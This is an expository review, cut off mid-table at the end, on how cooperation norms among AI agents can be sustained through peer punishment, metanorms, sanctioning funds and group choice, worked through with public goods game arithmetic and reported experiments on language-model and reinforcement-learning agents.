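# Cooperation norms among AI agents under sanctions, exit and selection between groups

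## The dilemma and how it is modelled

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by leaving the effort to the others, although all of them would be better off if everyone made it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AI assistants may face. Many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send as many requests as suit its own user, or hold back. If too many send freely, the service throttles everyone and all the users wait longer. One assistant's restraint hardly shortens anybody's wait, and it disadvantages its own user every time. The assistants are anonymous to each other and have no way to negotiate, and they decide too fast for users to approve each decision. Something similar has already happened with crawlers collecting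 training data for language models, which competed for downloads from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of those sites offline.

A cooperator is an agent that gives something up to help its group, and a defector is one that takes the benefit without giving anything up. A cooperation norm is a shared standard of contribution that most members follow, and others disapprove of or punish anyone who violates it. Such a norm might last among the assistants because violators are penalised, or because assistants can leave a service that defectors have ruined. It might also last because the provider penalises a whole group for what some members do, or because people copy the groups that do well. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities with small formal games, most often the public goods game.

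### The public goods game

Each of n agents holds an endowment of e tokens. Agent i puts c_i tokens into a common pot and keeps the rest. The rules then multiply the pot by a factor r and divide the result equally among all n agents, including those that put in nothing. Agent i's payoff is

π_i = e − c_i + (r/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

Each token an agent contributes returns r/n tokens to that agent and r tokens to the group as a whole. If r is between 1 and n, the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses.

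Take five agents with 10 tokens each and a factor of 3. A contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to its contributor and 3 to the group. If each agent contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs depend only on how many contribute:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 | 130 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 110 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 90 |
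| 1 | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

When all five contribute, each gets 30. When nobody does, each keeps its 10. A lone defector gets 34 and leaves the others with 24, so it gains 4 by defecting. The gain is 4 whatever the rest of the group does, which is why self-interested agents end up in the bottom row. The defector also finishes 10 ahead of each contributor. The difference between these two figures matters a good deal for imitation, because an agent that compares itself with its neighbours sees the gap of 10 rather than the gain of 4.

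### Related games

The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players. If two agents hold 10 tokens each and the factor is 1.5, each ends with 15 when both contribute and 10 when both defect. If only one defects, it ends with 17.5 and its partner with 7.5.

In a common-pool resource game, agents take from a stock that regrows. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, with n agents, an agent that holds back takes a fraction 1/(2n) of the stock each round, and an agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much. The remaining stock, S, then grows by 2S(1 − S/K), where K is the largest stock the environment can carry. For example, five agents might start with a full stock of 20. If all hold back, they take 2 each, and the remaining 10 grows back to 20. If one harvests intensively, it takes 4, and the stock recovers only to 17.6. If all five harvest intensively, they take 4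 each and nothing is left to regrow. Intensive harvesting can therefore leave less for later rounds, which harms the defector too if the game goes on long enough.

In the collective-risk game, a group's total contributions must reach a threshold. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Everyone keeps their remaining units if the pot reaches 120; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. A player who contributes an equal share of 20 when the others do the same keeps 20 for certain. If that player contributes nothing, the group misses its target, and the player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Contributing is therefore worthwhile once p reaches one half, provided that the others contribute. If nobody else does, one player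 cannot reach the target alone and does best to contribute nothing. So at high risk there are two kinds of equilibrium, and the agents have to coordinate on the one in which the group reaches its target. In the public goods game, by contrast, each player always has an incentive to contribute nothing.

### Imitation, mutation and invasion

Game theorists at first worked out what fully rational players would do. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price replaced reasoning with reproduction, so that strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic reading of this idea, in which successful organisms have more offspring, from a cultural one, in which agents copy others who are doing better. Such copying, called payoff-biased imitation, takes very little intelligence and fits software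 more naturally than genetic reproduction does.

The usual formula for it is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical mechanics. An agent with payoff π_f looks at a randomly chosen role model with payoff π_m and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w(π_f − π_m)))

The number w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0, the agent copies the other with probability 0.5. When w is very large, it almost always copies whoever earns more, however small the difference. With w = 0.1 in the five-agent game, a contributor earning 24 copies a defector earning 34 with probability 0.73, and the defector copies the contributor with probability 0.27. Because agents can make the mistake of copying someone who earns less, a small population can drift against its own interests.

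Imitation can only spread behaviour that some agent already shows, so modellers add mutation, in which an agent occasionally switches to a random strategy regardless of what it earns. A norm is stable against invasion if a rare mutant earns less than the followers when nearly everyone follows the norm. In the running example, plain contribution is not stable, since the followers earn 30 tokens and the mutant earns 34. Defection is stable because defectors earn 10 and a lone contributor earns 6. To protect contribution in a large population, a mechanism has to remove the mutant's 4-token advantage. A mutant that earns exactly as much as the followers is a subtler problem, because nothing drives it out and its share can grow by chance.

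For very large populations, the replicator equation describes how strategies spread on average. Each strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's mean. If x is the share of contributors in the running example and groups form at random, the equation becomes dx/dt = −4x(1 − x). This is negative for any mixture, so cooperation declines from every mixed starting point. Traulsen and Hauert call this case dominance. They contrast it with bistability, in which both pure populations are stable and a threshold lies between them. Under bistability, a norm can last indefinitely once most agents follow it, even if it could not have spread from a handful of followers.

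In a finite population, chance affects the outcome, and the quantity of interest is the probability that a single mutant takes over. For a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage, this probability is 1/N, where N is the population size. For the running example, with 30 agents, random groups of five and w = 0.1, Traulsen and Hauert's formula gives a probability of about 38% for a single defector among contributors and about three in ten million for a single contributor among defectors.

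The size of the population also changes what imitators see. In the running example, the average gap between defectors and contributors is 4 + 24/(N − 1) tokens. That is 10 when the five agents of one group are the whole population, 4.8 when there are 30 agents, and close to 4 when there are thousands. Huynh and colleagues found that population size can determine which AI model imitation favours. They measured what five commercial models earned in mixed groups of six, then simulated Fermi imitation among them. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen by this process reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% for models picked at random. With 30 agents, the favoured model at moderate and high risk was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share. The favoured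 model switched at seven or eight agents. The winners changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed a competitor, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the finding that population size matters.

### What selection means for AI agents

People select among AI agents by copying some and discarding others. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training a model to the development of a single organism. They consider the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy closer to the selection pressures that determine which organisms reproduce. Users adopt models and instructions that they hear work well for others. Developers keep the models that perform well after release and retrain or replace the rest. Operators also duplicate agents, which is far easier than biological reproduction because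 one training run can serve millions of copies.

The people choosing agents may compare individuals or groups, and this affects which agents they favour. A user who copies a neighbour's assistant is comparing individual payoffs, which are highest for defectors in a public goods game. A firm that keeps a whole team of agents because the team performs well is comparing groups, and groups with more contributors do better.

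Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small example of selection on AI agents. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before any task), solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, agents paid for every token (fragment of text) they produced, and output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalised it and nobody had meant to change it. Selection had these effects even though the agents did not know the payment rules, had no memory and got no feedback.

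The same experiment exposes a weakness in the standard models, which usually treat mutation as blind. Pilgrim and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the prompts, and they ran a control in which agents were replaced at random. Accuracy in the control drifted from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model may have biases that could move a population towards or away from cooperation. Imitation by users is also an idealisation. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model of it omits brand loyalty, switching costs and everything users care about besides payoff. They treat it as a guide to the direction of selection pressure and make no claim about how fast a real market would change.

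### Coded strategies, learners and language models

This research uses three kinds of artificial population. In the oldest, every agent follows a fixed coded strategy, such as "always contribute" or "contribute if most others did last round". The agent may react to events within a game, but it never revises its strategy. Only the share of agents using each strategy changes. Working with a fixed set of strategies makes exact calculation possible, but it also limits the results, because a norm that is stable against every strategy in the model may fail against one that nobody thought of.

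Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, taking an action more often when it has led to high reward. They can find strategies that no one wrote down. Hammond and colleagues cite learners that developed tool use and coordination from a simple game of hide-and-seek. Such an agent ordinarily responds to its own rewards and not to those of its neighbours. That difference alone can lead it to contribute where agents that imitate high earners would defect. If the factor in the five-agent game were 6 instead of 3, a lone defector would earn 58 and each of its neighbours 48. Neighbours that imitated high earners would copy the defector, even though it would have earned 60 by contributing. An agent that tried both actions and compared its own rewards would learn to contribute.

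Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove a more general result of this sort for populations whose members may differ in what they can contribute and earn. When agents copy others with higher payoffs, the rate of cooperation has an upper limit, which rules based on an agent's own actual and possible payoffs can exceed. Their agents are not reinforcement learners in the full sense, so the theorem is only a reason for caution in applying results from one kind of model to another. Hammond and colleagues also point out that many results about learning agents assume that all the other agents learn in the same way, which is unrealistic outside the laboratory.

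In an LLM agent, a large language model produces the decisions or the strategy. The agent has habits from its training on text and usually does not learn anything lasting from the game's payoffs. Huynh and colleagues found that these habits can differ greatly from both theory and human behaviour. They tested five models of a kind that firms might plausibly deploy in large numbers. Four of the five contributed about 20 of their 40 units at every positive level of risk, whereas human groups under the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could help nobody. Several could correctly state which choice had the higher payoff but kept contributing as before.

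However, the habit is sensitive to the prompt's wording. When the prompt said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk dropped from 18 units to 0.3, while Grok 4.20 still contributed nearly 37. Each condition covered ten games, all in English. A population of such agents may look cooperative without any mechanism that sustains cooperation, and an experimenter who then adds punishment may credit it with cooperation that was already there by default.

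High contributions alone do not show that agents have a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that a norm also requires shared expectations about what others typically do and what one ought to do. They had twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four and privately asked each agent for both expectations after every round. Over 20 rounds the agents' answers converged, more closely on what others typically do than on what one ought to do. Having to report their expectations, and seeing those reports again in later rounds, also raised agents' contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens out of 10 in all four of the small language models tested.

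## Punishment by individual agents

Contribution fails in the five-agent game because a lone defector ends up 4 tokens better off than if it had contributed. The other members can try to take those tokens away through peer punishment, in which one member imposes a sanction (a penalty for breaking a norm) on another at its own expense.

### What it takes to deter a defector

Suppose any agent can pay 1 token after each round to take 3 tokens from another. A lone defector ends with 34 tokens if no one punishes it, and would have had 30 by contributing. If one of the four contributors punishes it, it keeps 31 and still comes out ahead. Two punishers leave it with 28, which is enough to deter it, and all four leave it with 22.

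More generally, if the others notice a defection with probability d, and m of them then take p tokens each, a self-interested agent contributes when

d × m × p > 4

If half of all defections go unnoticed, two punishers impose an expected loss of only 3, and the group needs a third.

Agents that imitate high earners may need a stronger deterrent. With two punishers, the defector earns 28 tokens, each punisher earns 23 and each other contributor earns 24, so an agent that copies the top earner in its group will still copy the defector. The defector earns less than the punishers, 22 tokens to their 23, only when all four contributors punish. This matters less in a large population, where most contributors belong to groups without a defector and earn 30.

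Punishment also destroys wealth. Four punishers spend 4 tokens to remove 12 from the defector, so the group's total falls from 130 to 114. If the punishment makes the defector contribute in the next round, that round's total rises to 150, and the gain of 20 over the original 130 exceeds the 16 lost. If the defector keeps defecting, the group would have been richer without punishing it.

### Contributors who do not punish

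If one of the four contributors doesn't punish, the other three take 9 tokens from the defector. The defector ends with 25, so defection is still unprofitable. Each punisher ends with 23 tokens, and the contributor that didn't punish ends with 24. That contributor is a second-order free-rider, because it contributes but leaves the cost of punishing to others.

Payoff-biased imitation therefore favours agents that contribute without punishing. At first this does not reduce contributions. In randomly formed groups, a defector loses on average 12 tokens multiplied by the share of agents that punish, so punishment deters defection as long as that share is above a third. Once it falls below a third, defecting again earns more than contributing, and contributions decline.

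Punishers can nevertheless become established if defectors start contributing once punished. Consider a group in which one agent contributes and punishes, while the other four defect until someone punishes them and contribute from then on. In the first round, the punisher gets 6 tokens from the game and spends 4 on punishment, leaving it with 2. Each of its partners gets 16 and loses 3 to punishment. All five then earn 30 in every later round. Over ten rounds, the punisher collects 272 tokens, slightly less than the 283 each partner collects but far more than the 100 collected by each member of a group without a punisher.

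Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishment that brings the punisher a net benefit may spread when it is rare but can't exceed a modest frequency, a result they credit to a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Its frequency is limited because punishers provide a public good for their group, and contributors who don't punish can exploit them just as defectors exploit contributors.

How serious this is depends on the modeller's assumptions. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) let agents punish only some of the time and let free-riders reform once punished. Both changes make punishing much cheaper. In the running example, four agents can deter a defection if each punishes it with a probability just above one third, which costs each of them about a third of a token on average instead of a whole one.

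Earlier models usually assumed that the agents who contribute are also the ones who punish. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) separates the two decisions, has the same players meet repeatedly, and finds that punishment is in the punisher's own interest under many of the conditions typical of economic experiments. Under those conditions, there is no second-order dilemma to solve. This is plausible in the five-agent game, where each restored contribution is worth 6 tokens a round to every other member, so an agent that could reform a defector by itself would benefit from spending a few tokens to do it. But the agent has to meet the same defector again, and its own punishment has to be needed to reform it, since the agent does better to let others punish if they would do so anyway. Neither condition is likely to hold for anonymous assistants sharing a busy online service.

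### Metanorms and the moralists

If failing to punish is the problem, a group can punish that too. Robert Axelrod proposed this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) and called the rule a metanorm: members sanction those who let a violation pass, as well as the violator. Boyd and Richerson then built it into a strategy of their own in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, give plain-language versions of four strategies based on that model:

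- A cooperator-punisher always contributes and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator always contributes and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then contributes for good without punishing anyone.
- A moralist always contributes, and punishes defectors, agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that fail to punish those non-punishers.

In a group of three moralists, one easy-going cooperator and one defector, each moralist pays 1 token to punish the defector, then 1 more to punish the easy-going agent for not joining in. The easy-going agent loses 9 tokens and ends with 15. It would have ended with 23 if it had helped punish the defector, so staying out of the punishing is no longer profitable among moralists.

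Punishing non-punishers may lead to a regress, because someone must also punish the agents that fail to do it, and then the agents that neglect that duty. Boyd and Richerson's moralist deals with this by punishing all these failures in the same way. Henrich and Boyd doubt that adding further orders of punishment solves the problem by itself, since it pushes the free-rider problem back a step. They add a weak tendency to copy the majority. Fewer agents break the rule at each further order, so enforcing it reduces the punisher's payoff less, until even this weak tendency is enough to outweigh the loss.

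The words "or Anything Else" in the 1992 title matter as much as the result on cooperation, because moralists punish deviation from a norm whether or not the deviation is harmful. If a norm required every agent to throw away 5 tokens a round, an agent that refused would save 5 but lose 12 to four moralists, so everyone would obey and be poorer. Any behaviour is stable if agents lose less by following it than by being punished for refusing. A norm's survival is therefore no evidence that it benefits the group.

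The presence of moralists also does not explain how a norm begins. A single moralist among four agents that always defect gets 6 tokens, spends 4 on punishment and is left with 2, while each defector still has 13. This is the bistability described earlier, in which moralists can maintain a norm that most agents already follow, but a few of them cannot establish it against committed defectors. A norm is more likely to begin when the defectors reform, or when agents may stay out of the game.

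### When punishing becomes cheap

How much an agent spends on punishing depends on how often others defect. In a large population, a contributor earns 4 tokens less than a defector however few defectors there are, but a punisher earns less than a contributor who doesn't punish only when someone defects. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) built their model in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* on this asymmetry. If every agent tries to contribute but defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, a punisher in the five-agent game spends an average of 0.04 tokens a round. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.1, it copies a contributor who doesn't punish with probability 0.501, compared with 0.5 if their payoffs were equal, so selection against punishers is very weak.

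This is only partly reassuring. Without violations, moralists and easy-going cooperators both earn 30, so easy-going cooperators can accumulate by chance until the group can no longer deter defection. Occasional defections keep members punishing and reveal who isn't doing their share of it. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, mention another way to find these second-order free-riders, which is already a step towards a sanctioning institution: members pay into a common fund for fines before the game, so a missing payment shows up even when nobody has defected.

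Coordination can also reduce how much each punisher loses. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which agents first signal that they are willing to punish, at little loss to themselves, and act only when enough others have signalled too. An agent would lose by punishing alone, but a quorum gains. The model also assumes that each punisher loses less as more take part. If removing 12 tokens from a defector took 4 tokens of effort however many agents shared the work, one agent acting alone would give up 4 tokens, and each agent in a group of four would give up 1. When willing punishers are few, they risk only the small loss from signalling, which makes it much easier for punishment to start.

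Experiments with people provide some evidence that the cost of punishing matters. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive generations of participants played ten rounds each. The first groups, of ten newcomers, contributed about 45 cents on average. Where punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high over the generations. At 2 cents they dipped and recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they fell to a fairly low level after nine. In one of the 1-cent series, participants punished less and less over eight generations but kept contributing, roughly as one would expect when deterrence works and punishment is seldom needed.

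Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in laboratory experiments but argues that field evidence does not support the claim that it sustains cooperation in ordinary life. He draws on ethnographic evidence on decentralised punishment and the history of institutions for managing common resources.

### Punishing the wrong agents

The punishers described so far have targeted defectors, but an agent that can take 3 tokens from another agent can also take them from a cooperator. Punishing cooperators is called antisocial punishment. People do this too, though *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes it as an exception, since players of economic games mostly punish defectors.

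Antisocial punishment makes deterrence harder because contributors now have something to fear as well. What counts is the difference between the two expected losses:

loss from defecting − loss from contributing > 4

If hostile agents take an average of 3 tokens from each contributor, the loss from defecting has to exceed 7 tokens. The group then needs three punishers taking 3 tokens each, instead of two.

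Reputation may help with both this problem and second-order free-riding. An agent that accepts a loss to punish a defector shows that it will make sacrifices for the group, and others may prefer it as a partner. The agent gains overall if better partners bring it more than it lost by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi add that bystanders who punish may gain more reputation than victims who do, because a victim's punishment can look like revenge. But agents competing for reputation can also improve their relative standing by harming rivals, who may be the most cooperative agents. Whether reputation supports or undermines the norm then depends on how much reputation an agent loses by attacking a cooperator.

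### Reinforcement learners that can punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested reputation on agents that had to learn on their own to punish. Five reinforcement learners played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and the researchers ran each experiment 20 times. Each agent used separate neural networks to choose a partner, to play and to decide whether to punish. In some populations the players could punish each other directly, in others only uninvolved agents could punish them (third-party punishment), and some had both.

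Every agent had a public score. Cooperating added 1 to it, defecting subtracted 1, punishing a defector added 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. Punishing took 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target was a defector, the environment also gave the punisher a reward, and the outcome depended entirely on the size of that reward.

When the reward for punishing a defector was 7, punishers lost 3 units net. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, including those in which agents could see reputations and choose partners. When the reward was 12, punishers gained 2 units net, and every kind of population learned to cooperate. A small direct gain for punishers therefore overcame the second-order free-riding that had persisted despite reputation and partner choice.

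The negative result comes from a test that was rather unfavourable to punishers. A punisher had to give up 3 units to take 3 from a defector, whereas in the running example giving up 1 token takes away 3. A bad reputation also did limited damage, because every agent could choose a partner for each episode and the chosen partner could not refuse, so even agents with a very bad reputation always had someone to play with. Punishers might do better where agents can shun those with a bad reputation.

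With the profitable version of direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, which discouraged agents from learning to cooperate. After about 140 episodes they increasingly targeted defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. Defectors then became scarce, so looking for them was less profitable and agents punished less. This reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors, and roughly a tenth of the population kept defecting.

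Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and populations with both kinds cooperated most and got there fastest. But they also earned the lowest total reward, because every punishment reduced it. Punishing a defector gave the punisher 2 and took 3 from the target, a net loss of 1, while punishing a cooperator reduced the two agents' combined reward by 13. Agents that could act as third parties never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, perhaps because cooperation spread so quickly that they had little practice with defectors. Direct punishment with partner choice left some defection but yielded the highest total reward, so the rate of cooperation alone is a misleading measure of how well these populations did.

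Letting agents see reputations when they decided whether to punish led to defection under both direct and third-party punishment. The results were broadly similar for populations of 5 to 30 agents.

These agents learned to punish from experience, without being instructed to. But the environment identified the defectors for them and rewarded them for punishing the right target. The punisher received 12 while the defector lost only 3, so an operator who copied the scheme would have to supply the other 9 from another source.

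Agents can also learn from each other which behaviour to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) built agents that could observe every sanction. Each agent used these observations to train a classifier of what the group approved and disapproved of. The agents learned the content of the norms this way, but the designers built in the motivation to punish in accord with the group. Norms emerged, and under some conditions they improved the collective outcome. Because such agents support whatever punishment their group already practises, Boyd and Richerson's "anything else" applies to them too, and they could enforce norms that have nothing to do with cooperation.

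### Language models playing moralists

Language models can follow a rule about punishment without being trained on the game. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues wrote Boyd and Richerson's strategies into the prompts of eight agents running on Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. The agents shared simulated restaurant meals in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating, and ordering the premium meal counted as defecting. After each meal, the agents could punish each other, and then a Fermi rule with w = 1 determined whether an agent adopted another's strategy.

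The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, with two starting populations and three ways of specifying the punishment. In one version, the prompt gave no numbers, so the model chose them. In the other two, the target lost 3 or 6 times what the punisher gave up.

| Starting population | No numbers given | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
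| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

The contrast between the first column and the other two fits the deterrence condition. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that when the model was free to set penalties, it chose ones too small to offset the advantage of defecting. The difference between 3 to 1 and 6 to 1 is much less meaningful. Once everybody contributes and punishes, moralists and cooperator-punishers behave identically, so they earn the same and which type prevails is a matter of chance. The reversed order between the two rows is unsurprising in a population of eight with one run per cell.

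The agents' prompts told them whom to punish, and they made the prescribed choice of meal every time. A formula then determined which strategies spread. The experiment shows that a language model can follow a moralist's instructions reliably enough for the already known dynamics to appear. It did not test whether a model would adopt such a strategy unprompted.

### Language models sharing a lake

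*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives agents more freedom. Ten agents play villagers who fish from a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each decides how hard to fish, has to eat a fixed amount every day, and starves if its accumulated payoff falls below zero. The agents are not told how effort turns into catch or how the stock regrows. Each starts with a personal maxim, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or, for selfish agents, "Compete to harvest more than others".

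After fishing, each agent sees what the others did and earned, and may choose one agent to punish at a cost to itself. Each agent then proposes a policy for the village, and the agents vote on the proposals. The winning text goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. The agents decide whether and whom to punish, but the prompt introduces the idea with a question about whether to punish those who violate the standards.

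Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple coded agents. When they switched punishment off at round 15, cooperation collapsed and the stock ran down faster than when punishment continued. This supports the basic claim about deterrence, but their list of parameters sets the cost of punishing to zero. If the simulations used that value, punishers gave up nothing, so the coded agents never faced the second-order problem.

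The researchers then compared seven language models over at most 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first villager starved, so a village could fail by fishing too little as well as too much. With a fast-growing stock, villages of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1 first cut its target effort to 0.6 of the maximum and later raised it slightly, whereas GPT-4o lowered its target more slowly and then held it steady. With a slow-growing stock, the models differed much less, and villages of smaller models collapsed early whatever maxims they started with. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is little help in choosing agents now.

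To find out what helped the villages survive, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system for three of the models. Villages with neither the vote nor any view of their neighbours' results survived 16.2 rounds on average. Those that saw the results but had no vote survived 17.6, and those with only the vote survived 27.1. The mean across all four versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for the complete system if each version had the same number of runs. That is fewer than with the vote alone, so seeing the neighbours' results may have done some harm. Agents that imitate short-term winners on a lake are imitating those who overfish, which is the same mistake as copying the defector with 28 tokens.

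The benefit of voting varied widely. With the vote alone, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds and those of the other two models lasted 32.3. Villages that started out selfish did especially well in this version, lasting 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared rule can outperform the complete system, but their significance test compares the selfish villages with all villages that had only the vote, so it does not test that claim.

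The researchers left punishment available to the language models in all of these versions and do not report how often the agents used it. A village may have survived because its members feared a fine, or because they read the agreed policy in their prompt and followed it.

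## Sanctioning institutions and the choice to join them

Peer punishment depends on some agent being willing to give up some of its own payoff each time another agent defects. A group can also set up a sanctioning institution in advance, a set of rules or a common fund that sanctions on behalf of the group. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the general method, in which the institution subtracts a sanction from the payoff of any agent that breaks the rules. If the sanction is larger than the gain from breaking them, the outcome that is best for the group becomes an equilibrium. In the five-agent game, the sanction has to exceed 4 tokens. This method leaves open who funds enforcement, the problem that made peer punishment fragile.

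### A fund that members pay into beforehand

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares peer punishment with pool punishment, in which agents pay into a fund for sanctions before the game starts, without knowing whether anyone will defect. Hauert (2010), a co-author, points out that paying beforehand makes second-order free-riders easy to identify.

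Suppose each of the five agents can pay a fee of 1 token before the game, and each fee adds 3 tokens to the fine for every offender. An agent that both defects and skips the fee pays one fine. If the other four agents pay the fee and contribute, the fifth ends up with the following:

| The fifth agent's choice | Only defectors are fined | Non-payers are fined too |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee and contributes | 29 | 29 |
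| Contributes but does not pay the fee | 30 | 18 |
| Defects and does not pay the fee | 22 | 22 |

If the fund fines only defectors, an agent gains 1 token by skipping the fee. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.1, an agent that pays then copies one that doesn't with probability 0.525. The corresponding probability for peer punishers was only 0.501 when defections were rare, so the fund makes second-order free-riding worse. Fewer agents pay, and once only one agent pays, the fine of 3 tokens no longer deters defection. If the fund also fines non-payers, skipping the fee saves 1 token but loses 12 in fines, and the probability of copying a non-payer drops to 0.25.

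Sigmund and colleagues' simulations of imitating agents gave the same ordering. Peer punishers did better than pool punishers when pool punishment exempted second-order free-riders, and worse when it included them.

The fund provides this stability but costs 5 tokens every round, even if nobody defects. Peer punishers spend almost nothing when defections are rare, so peer punishment is cheaper while it lasts. But members of a working fund still end up with 29 tokens each, compared with 10 in a group where nobody contributes.

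A fund is also hard to start. A single agent that pays into the fund and contributes among four defectors ends with 5 tokens, while each defector still has 13 after a fine of 3. In lecture slides on the model, Sigmund notes that pool punishment emerges only if taking part in the game is voluntary.

Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, note that fining non-payers presupposes a rule that not paying is wrong, yet nobody has agreed to such a rule before the fund exists. They conjecture that people tend to infer guilt from punishment, so punishing an outsider who has no one to defend him can create the impression that a rule already existed. They do not test this idea. An operator of AI agents can avoid the problem by writing the rule into the platform before any agent arrives. Sasaki and colleagues also cite studies in which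 people were more likely to prefer pool punishment to peer punishment when second-order free-riders faced fines.

### People choosing between groups

In the models so far, agents have to accept whatever system of punishment their group has. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, published by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in 2006, describes an experiment in which people could choose. Before each round of a public goods game, participants joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group without sanctions. The institution only makes sanctions possible, and individual members still have to pay for them, as they do under peer punishment.

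Participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, then increasingly moved to the group with them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later repeated the design with language models, reports that 92.9% of the human participants had chosen the sanctioning group by the final rounds. It also reports that members contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average, that free-riding had nearly disappeared, and that people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

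The running example suggests why people might move. In a group where contributions have collapsed, each member gets 10 tokens, while a contributor in a group that successfully deters defection gets 30. A defector who moves for the higher payoff has to start contributing to avoid punishment, so the sanctioning group can take in former defectors without its own contributions collapsing. But the sanctioning group offers this higher payoff only once it is working well, and some members have to pay for punishment in the early rounds, before the rewards are apparent.

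### Language models offered the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents, all running the same language model, play 15 rounds of this game. In each round, an agent chose a group and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group then had another 20 tokens they could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

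Agents in the sanction-free group evidently received the second 20 tokens too. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini chose that group 72% of the time and averaged 39.8 tokens a round, but they could have averaged at most 29 if that group had not received the second 20 tokens. So neither group gave its members more tokens by default. If all seven agents contributed everything to the same group, each would end the round with 52 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each would have 40.

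The agents could see what everyone had done in recent rounds, but the researchers shuffled the names every round, so no agent could build a reputation. Agents could not talk to each other. The prompt explained the rules without suggesting a goal or a norm.

The researchers tested ordinary language models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

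| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
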